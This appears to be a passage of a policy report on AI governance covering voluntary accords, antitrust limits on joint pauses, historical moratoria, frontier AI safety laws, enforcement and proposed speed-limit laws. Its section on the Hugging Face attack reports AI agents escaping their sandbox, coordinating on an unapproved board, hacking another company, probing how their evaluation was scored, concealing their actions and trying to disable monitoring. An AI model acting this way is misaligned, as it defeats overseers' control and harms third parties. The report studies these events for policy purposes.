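- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and oversees repairs.

The accord reported in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is a voluntary version of conduct rules. The wording the article quotes covers training as well as deployment, so it is broader than a rule that applies only on release. But none of the accord's four layers limits the pace of development or specifies when a company must stop.

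It also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can sue companies that deceive their customers. It might therefore have a case against a signatory that lied about its audits, but not against one that openly withdrew, because that would deceive nobody.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Joe Biden, dismissed the accord and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The accord does mention that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.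 Its main practical value so far may be that six companies have publicly agreed on what good practice includes, which would make it harder for them to call the same duties unworkable later.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to stop

A company that stops alone takes all the losses from a decision that benefits everyone. Its customers can switch to a rival within days, and its researchers may leave for a laboratory that is still training. A joint stop would remove much of this problem, since no company would fall behind the others that joined.

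American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree to stop together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can decide on its own to delay a product, but rivals that agree to a delay may owe customers three times their losses.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and left such judgements to Congress. An agreement among AI companies to limit the pace of research would rest on a similar argument. A shared method for testing models would be easier to defend, because the companies could go on competing.

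Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that four paying subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California on September 18. They say the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the leaders of the other three publicly supported it. They also say slower progress makes a subscription worth less. The plaintiffs will have to show an actual agreement, and a few public statements of support may not be enough. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to advise against further talks about slowing down.

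Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one before starting work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration suspected that the leading companies wanted to keep out competitors, as did Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, objected to companies seeking exemptions while also lobbying for new regulation. Senator Josh Hawley ruled out any exemption.

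Congress has been less uniformly hostile than this suggests. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026. Lawyers also disagree about whether an exemption is necessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could already separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

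The plaintiffs in California accept that each company may slow down by itself and that all of them may ask Congress for rules. If they are right about the law, companies can either slow down separately, which is costly, or wait for a legislature to restrain them all. A law requiring every developer to stop would avoid the antitrust problem.

### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from different organisms and grow them in bacteria. Some feared that an altered gut bacterium might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply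 in bacteria.

Nobody inspected laboratories for compliance. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the general pause with precautions that depended on the risk of each experiment. Riskier experiments needed stronger physical barriers and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines, which were binding on the researchers it funded.

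Berg later wrote that everyone observed the pause. He was not a neutral witness, but no important breach has come to light. The guidelines that followed had penalties. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal research money after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval. Congress debated extending the rules to private companies but never passed a law. NIH relaxed its guidelines as the dangers turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared.

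Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that he doubted the same approach would work for newer controversies. Most of the scientists involved in the 1970s worked at public institutions and could speak freely, while many of their successors work for companies with products to protect.

The second pause concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study it. After two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, leading flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop this work for 60 days. They extended the pause, and it lasted a year. In 2014, several accidents at federal laboratories involving anthrax and other pathogens renewed concern. That October the White House halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals.

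The funding pause initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for proposals that might create a potential pandemic pathogen. The government could enforce the pause easily because a laboratory that ignored it would lose its grant. But the pause did not cover private or foreign money, and it relied heavily on what researchers reported.

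A dispute over one grant shows how hard it can be to enforce a condition to stop research. In 2016 NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, continue studying bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, the researchers had to stop and tell NIH. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, and that the government had learned of it only years after the experiment. EcoHealth disputed that it had failed to report the result promptly.

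### Three restraints between countries

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva. They had no signed agreement, and each relied on its own instruments, which could detect radioactive debris and the shock waves from large explosions. France had not joined, and tested its first bomb in February 1960.

The moratorium lasted almost three years. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. Over the next two months it carried out dozens of tests, including the largest explosion in history. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks of the first Soviet test. The instruments had worked, but they could not detect preparations for testing. President John F. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviets had prepared in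 secret while negotiating. He added that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never take place. The pause benefited the Soviet Union at the expense of the United States because only the Soviets had kept their test program ready.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. The treaty therefore covered roughly the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, but underground testing continued for decades. France and China refused to sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

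The international ban on commercial whaling let members opt out. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Under its 1946 founding convention, a member that objected within 90 days was not bound. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan did the same after the United States threatened its access to American fishing waters. Japan stopped commercial whaling in 1988.

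Japan then continued to kill whales under permits for scientific research, which the convention allowed. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic program did not qualify as research. In 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway had resumed in 1993 under its objection to the ban, and Iceland resumed in 2006. Even so, the world catch fell from tens of thousands of whales a year in the 1960s to no more than a few thousand, and several species have recovered. By 1982 whaling was a shrinking industry with cheap substitutes for most of its products, so most countries gave up little by voting for the ban.

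Earlier limits on whaling had failed partly because of cheating. Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham studied Soviet records and found that between 1948 and 1979 the country's fleets killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported. The worst cheating declined after 1972, when foreign observers began to sail on whaling ships.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It prohibited countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it had no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

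The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that the program employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Details of the program reached the West only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Countries later negotiated an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

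### How AI compares

These five cases are a small, selective sample. Adding the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, for instance, would make the record look better. The cases can suggest what helps restraint last, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate for AI.

| Case | Who had to stop | Could others see a breach? | Commercial stakes | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
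| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | A small research community | Rarely, except through colleagues | Low at first | Binding conditions on public grants, but no federal law |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three governments | Large tests yes, preparations no | Very low, but high military stakes | A treaty in 1963 covering tests that others could detect |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Laboratories with federal grants | Partly, through reports to the funder | Low | Special review before funding |
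| Commercial whaling, from 1986 | A few whaling countries | Usually, once observers sailed with fleets | Moderate and falling | The ban was binding, but countries could object or leave |
| Biological weapons, from 1975 | All countries in the treaty | Hardly at all | Low for weapons, high for related medicine | The treaty was already binding, but inspection talks failed |

Voluntary restraint worked best when it was short and led to enforceable rules. The biologists of 1974 held a conference within a year and had official guidelines within two. The nuclear powers had no agreed rules after almost three years, and their moratorium collapsed. Anthropic's delay has a target date in January but no agreed rule to replace it, and the White House accord mentions legislation only as a future possibility.

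Binding rules did not guarantee success. The biological weapons treaty was law, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. The 1963 treaty banned an act that other countries could detect, but the biological one did not. AI has features of both cases. A frontier training run needs so many chips and so much power that the site is hard to hide. But the same site can serve customers, test safety methods or train a prohibited model, just as a vaccine plant can also grow pathogens for weapons. Other countries could find the site and still not know how it was being used.

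A handful of frontier AI companies can negotiate more easily than hundreds of laboratories. But NIH could enforce its rules because it funded the research, whereas frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who mostly want faster progress. A government would therefore have to create the power to punish a breach. The commercial stakes are also far higher than in any of the five cases. Whaling came closest, and Japan, Norway and Iceland all found ways to continue whaling even though the industry was in decline.

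The people asking for restraint also differed in their power to stop the work. Berg and his colleagues ran laboratories and could postpone their own experiments, while most signers of the July 2026 letter on pacing are employees of companies whose executives decide what to train.

Evidence gathered after 1974 suggested that recombinant DNA was safer than its critics had feared, so scientists never had to hold back for long. The AI incidents of 2026, by contrast, made people more worried. If the concern proves justified, AI developers may have to hold back for years despite growing commercial pressure. The longest voluntary pause described here, the nuclear moratorium, lasted three years.

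## What do AI safety laws require, and has enforcing them changed anything?

Unlike a company's own pledge, a law can come with deadlines, inspectors and fines. The European Union and California already have laws aimed at the most capable AI models, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All four are conduct rules, which require developers to plan for severe risks, publish information and report accidents.

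### The four laws

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds | Developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds |
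| Main duties | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the most capable models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports | Largely the same as California | Largely the same as California, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
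| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | State attorney general |
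| Power to stop training or internal use | No express power | None | None | None |
| Power to stop release | Yes, within the EU | None | None | None |

The Illinois act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two American laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the California law applies to anyone who has trained a model above the compute threshold or has started to, so it can cover a developer with nothing to sell yet. But most of its duties depend on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no customers would be exempt from those duties, however capable its model was.

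SB 53's central requirement is a frontier AI framework, a document in which each large developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, reduces the risks it finds, protects its model weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new model, which includes the model's intended uses, the results of the risk assessments, and outside evaluators' role in them (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

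Under SB 53, a developer largely sets the standard it must meet. The law does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much, but a developer can break it by falling short of its own framework, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a demanding one. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and did not prevent the change. Even so, a company that ignores its published framework now risks a fine as well as embarrassment.

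Illinois adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An auditor can catch a company that skipped a test it promised to run. But if the promised test was poor, the company can pass the audit without being safe. The company also pays its auditor, an arrangement that has long raised doubts about independence in financial auditing.

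The European rules apply to more companies and require more of them. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and have a copyright policy, wherever the company is based. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It must also secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in details, such as a two-day deadline for first reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies may refuse to sign the code, but must then show that they comply with the act in another way.

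### Who can stop a model?

Only the European Commission has a clear power to stop a release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a company merely for refusing to answer an information request. The AI Act also lets the Commission require a provider to withdraw or recall a model already on the market.

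These powers apply to the European market. The act largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on sale, and it gives the Commission no express power to halt a training run. If the Commission blocked an American model, its developer could keep training it in the United States and use it there to build the next one. The act therefore leaves out the stage that people who mainly fear recursive self-improvement consider most dangerous, though the power to block or recall a model is much more useful against criminals who might use it after release.

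The New York and California legislatures first passed stronger bills than the ones that became law. New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely, and would have let the attorney general seek a court order against a developer whose model threatened public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later.

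### When does a fine deter?

A company that is thinking of skipping a costly precaution can compare what it would gain with what it would expect to pay. In the simplest version of an approach that the economist Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968, a fine deters the company when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that a regulator catches and punishes the breach, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

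Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue has a new model that will raise its revenue by 10%, and a required safety test would delay the release by a month. Skipping the test would gain the company about $167 million in sales, ignoring costs. Even a certain fine of $1 million wouldn't deter it, because it would still gain $166 million. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of yearly revenue, would be $600 million, which would deter the company if the chance of punishment were above about 28%. If regulators catch only one such breach in ten, the expected fine is $60 million, which is less than the company would gain by skipping the test.

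A one-million-dollar fine is very little in this industry. In 2024, OpenAI spent more than that on research compute every two hours, on average. The fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties, but 0.005% for the company in the example. The EU's percentage fine doesn't shrink relative to revenue as a company grows.

The American fines apply to each violation, so a prosecutor who can show many violations can ask for much more. A company that admits to skipping a test may also lose customers or employees, or face private lawsuits. This makes the laws stronger than the size of each fine suggests. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a company may gain far more than a month's sales from a violation. If a company thinks that leading the AI industry is worth $1 trillion, then raising its chance of leading by a tenth of a percentage point is worth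 $1 billion to it, so even the $600 million fine would not deter it.

A fine after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent the harm, and the company may be unable to pay for the damage. The law therefore has to punish missing precautions before anything goes wrong. Detecting violations is especially important because a skipped test leaves no victim to complain. Audits, whistleblower channels and incident reports can all raise the chance of catching a violation.

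### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident since these laws began to take effect happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company had relaxed the models' safeguards for the test. The agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them from reaching other companies' systems. According to OpenAI's account, reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), they entered Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

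The evaluator METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. By its own account, the company learned of the attack only days after it happened, when Hugging Face told it. This is a problem for any law that relies on companies to report incidents, because they cannot report an escape they haven't noticed.

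SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. California officials said it fell below the law's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

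The law has one category that requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026) reports that the agents tried to conceal what they had done, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking rather than deception. A prosecutor could have argued that the incident belonged in this category, but would have had difficulty proving that one break-in greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe.

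State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that narrowing the law had been a mistake. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. That rule might have covered the attack but probably would not have prevented it, since the report would have come afterwards, and OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly anyway. The bill's requirements for safeguards before training might have done more, if they had led OpenAI to build a better sandbox.

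In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the state to require companies to monitor for break-ins while they train and evaluate their models, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, pointed out that smaller competitors may find these safeguards harder to afford. That may be part of their appeal to OpenAI, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong, because the attack began at the stage the new duties would cover.

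OpenAI had already made changes of its own. It promised more isolated sandboxes, less internet access, tighter control of weights, and more compute for monitoring its models' written reasoning. It also paused some internal work on Astra, a model it was developing, after judging that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law requiring such safeguards would therefore also slow development somewhat, even if it set no explicit limit on the pace.

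### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. No court has ruled on the claims. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers, and that agents have since gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

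The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Focal News reports that the company's public log lists 28 incidents. If both figures are right, the company had publicly disclosed about a third of them. The total depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, and it could include minor incidents, such as an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page. But the complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases containing health information, so at least some of the alleged incidents were serious.

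Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. He says the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had cooperated with Bonta's office, had published technical and independent reports, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

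The title page of the complaint cites two statutes. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code lets officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law also lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still enter the case.

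SB 53 might have supported a direct claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If that document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, failing to follow it could be a violation even though nobody was hurt. But SB 53 allows only fines, of up to $1 million per violation. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the practices he objects to. He probably chose the older laws for those remedies and because SB 53 sets a high threshold for incidents.

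The size of the fines would depend on how a court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, counting violations by the number of misleading communications the company had sent. OpenAI's statements about safety reached a very large audience, so a similar method could produce a large fine if Bonta proves the statements were deceptive.

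A court order could matter more than the money. It might require OpenAI to use secure sandboxes and constant monitoring, or forbid certain tests until those are in place. Such a ban would be a small freeze imposed by a judge, and it could cover internal use, which no one can stop under the four AI laws. In a separate suit, nonprofits are using California's unfair-practices laws to seek a halt to frontier development itself.

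Such cases can be slow. California's public-nuisance case against makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. OpenAI's models could change completely before a trial. A judge can issue a preliminary order much sooner, but only after weighing the likely outcome and the harm to each side.

It is too early to credit the suit with making OpenAI safer. The company announced its main security improvements in August, before Bonta's office announced its investigation. Embarrassment, worried customers and fear of lawsuits may all have influenced the company, and it may also have sincerely wanted to prevent another attack. Its second training pause began on September 25 and lasted six days, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. Bonta served his subpoena on September 30, so the subpoena can't have caused the pause.

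### European and federal inquiries

OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. One reason is that the act's scope is unclear. A provider clearly has duties once its model is on the market. Its duties to the AI Office are less clear while it is still testing a new model privately, even though a test can cause the same kind of incident.

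The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and on August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about testing, security and incident reporting. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers before the office and had found it "very cooperative" until then. Now the office expects companies to have their documents ready. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could raise the chance of catching a breach.

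The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. It can check documents and commission tests, but it would struggle to study every frontier model as closely as the companies do. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine under these rules. The requests show that companies now have to answer questions, but they don't yet show that the answers have made any model safer.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design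 of its models.

The FTC has no AI safety law to enforce, and under its general consumer-protection powers it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. Instead it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. These penalties can be large, but they can take years. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 privacy order, which was about 9% of its 2018 revenue and three times the share that the AI Act allows.

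So far, general laws against deception and dangerous conduct have produced the strongest enforcement in the United States. New York and Illinois will soon be able to enforce their AI laws too. But a company that publicly describes its risks and accepts them may be harder to sue for deception than one that promises too much, which could tempt companies to promise less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, though they can still write a weak one.

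### Do inspections and fines work in other fields?

AI enforcement is so new that the best measurements of what inspections and fines achieve come from other fields. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied inspections by California's workplace safety agency, which chose some businesses in dangerous industries at random between 1996 and 2006. They compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which can make inspections look useless or even harmful.

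Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The inspected businesses had no detectable loss of jobs or sales, and were no more likely to close. This is good evidence that inspections can improve safety without ruining companies. Since costs fell by more than injuries did, the benefit was probably not confined to minor accidents.

The result is much harder to apply to AI catastrophes. Factory inspectors know what a missing guard rail looks like and how to fix it. An inspector at an AI company can check whether a sandbox has an internet connection, but nobody knows how to certify that a highly capable model has no dangerous goals. The study is therefore most relevant to security, monitoring and record-keeping, which are the weaknesses Bonta alleges at OpenAI.

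Nobody could repeat the experiment for catastrophes either. If accidents happen independently, a simple comparison would need roughly 1,700 accidents in each group to reliably distinguish a 9.4% reduction from chance. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and even one catastrophe at any of them would be unacceptable.

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward used pollution records from American pulp and paper mills to study how fines affected compliance with water-pollution limits. One additional fine on a mill reduced the violation rate across its state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, so mills that had not been fined also became more careful. Warnings and other measures without a financial penalty had no detectable effect.

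Regulators did not choose the mills at random, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the inspection study. A state might have fined a mill as part of a wider campaign against pollution, although Shimshack and Ward used statistical controls to reduce this problem. Their result suggests that a first substantial fine against an AI company could influence its competitors, which follow each other's legal troubles closely. It also suggests that information requests will achieve little if companies expect no penalty to follow.

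The mills also differed from AI developers in ways that made fines more effective. They measured their own discharges and had to report them regularly against a numerical limit, so regulators could usually see a violation. Their managers knew how to reduce pollution. SB 53 sets no numerical limit on risk, and companies may not notice their own breaches. A fine might persuade a developer to install better monitoring, but it could not make the developer answer an open scientific question.

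Progress on common accidents can give false reassurance about rare ones. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had relied too much on its low personal injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions. Similarly, an AI company could reduce fraud and data leaks among its customers while its most capable internal agents became harder to control.

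Regulators might learn more from near misses that resemble the catastrophe they fear. If California's figure of more than 80 is right, AI agents escape from sandboxes and try to disable monitoring often enough for inspectors to check whether these incidents become rarer after an audit or a fine. SB 53 does not require companies to report most of them, because they injure nobody. Requiring reports of every serious escape would make the effect of enforcement easier to measure, though a falling count could also mean that agents had become better at hiding.

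## Can a law limit how fast AI is developed?

The AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois regulate how developers behave but don't limit how fast they advance. In the second half of 2026, a forecasting group, a chief executive and a California senator each proposed a speed-limit law, which would restrict the pace of development. Capability has no agreed unit, and nobody knows how good a model will be before training it. A speed-limit law therefore has to restrict something an inspector can count or date, such as the use of chips or the age of a model, or rely on expert estimates of risk.

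### Four ways to write the limit

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues proposed four options for the United States. They would start with the simplest and move toward options that are better but harder to run, choosing either the second or the third.

| Option | What the law measures | Who checks | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Share of compute serving outside customers, which must be 100% | Auditors with wide access to the company | Any training run or research experiment |
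| Minimum shares | Shares of compute serving customers (perhaps 70%) and doing published safety research (perhaps 25%) | The same auditors | Serving customers with only 60%, or keeping safety results secret |
| Limit on models used in AI research | Time since a model finished training (perhaps 9 months) | Auditors who can see what the models are doing | Using a three-month-old model to write training code |
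| Risk ceiling | Estimated chance of an existential catastrophe (perhaps 1% a month) | Several independent risk assessors | Operating while the assessors' average is above the ceiling |

The pause is a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets training resume. Companies would have to leave idle any chips they didn't need to serve customers. The pause is simple because it allows no training at all, but companies could still prepare by generating training data before it began and finding cheaper ways to run existing models during it.

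Minimum shares would leave about 5% of compute for capability research. The safety share is the difficult part, because much research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows better than a regulator which kind of work it is doing. Lifland and colleagues would therefore make the company publish the code and results of everything it runs on its safety compute, apart from approved secrets such as a model's design. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. However, safety researchers might avoid experimenting on the newest models if they had to publish the details. The group would start with a minimum safety share of about 5%, adjust the publication rules, and raise the share later. Even then, it assumes in its modelling that safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would,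 which doubles the effective amount of capability research.

The customer share also has a loophole, because an outside firm could use the models to produce training data and sell it back to the developer. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. The government would also test the models' capabilities, partly with secret tests, and tighten the shares if progress was too fast.

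The third option restricts which models may help with AI research and leaves compute alone. Under a nine-month rule, the public could use a new model before it helped to build its successors, which would give outsiders time to find its faults. The rule would also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or secretly give the next model its own goals. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up research have less reason to object, because they would expect the rule to change little. But auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research. Asking a new model to fix training code clearly does, while asking it to summarise a scientific paper might not. Lifland and colleagues would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if the exceptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

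They consider the risk ceiling the best option in principle, because it slows a company only when slowing down makes it safer. A company could stay below the ceiling by choosing a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. Assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk for a coming period, and the government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company.

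The suggested ceiling is still very high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 40% after 17 months. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic aircraft failure per flight hour. Deciding whether a company is under the ceiling also takes judgement. METR already assesses some companies' risks with their consent, but its report includes no numerical estimates of them. A government could use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute limit that is the same for everyone.

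### Checking what the chips are doing

All four options require auditors to know how a company uses its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, recommends setting up this checking first. It limits nobody's research, so a government could begin before anyone agreed on a cap. The process has four steps:

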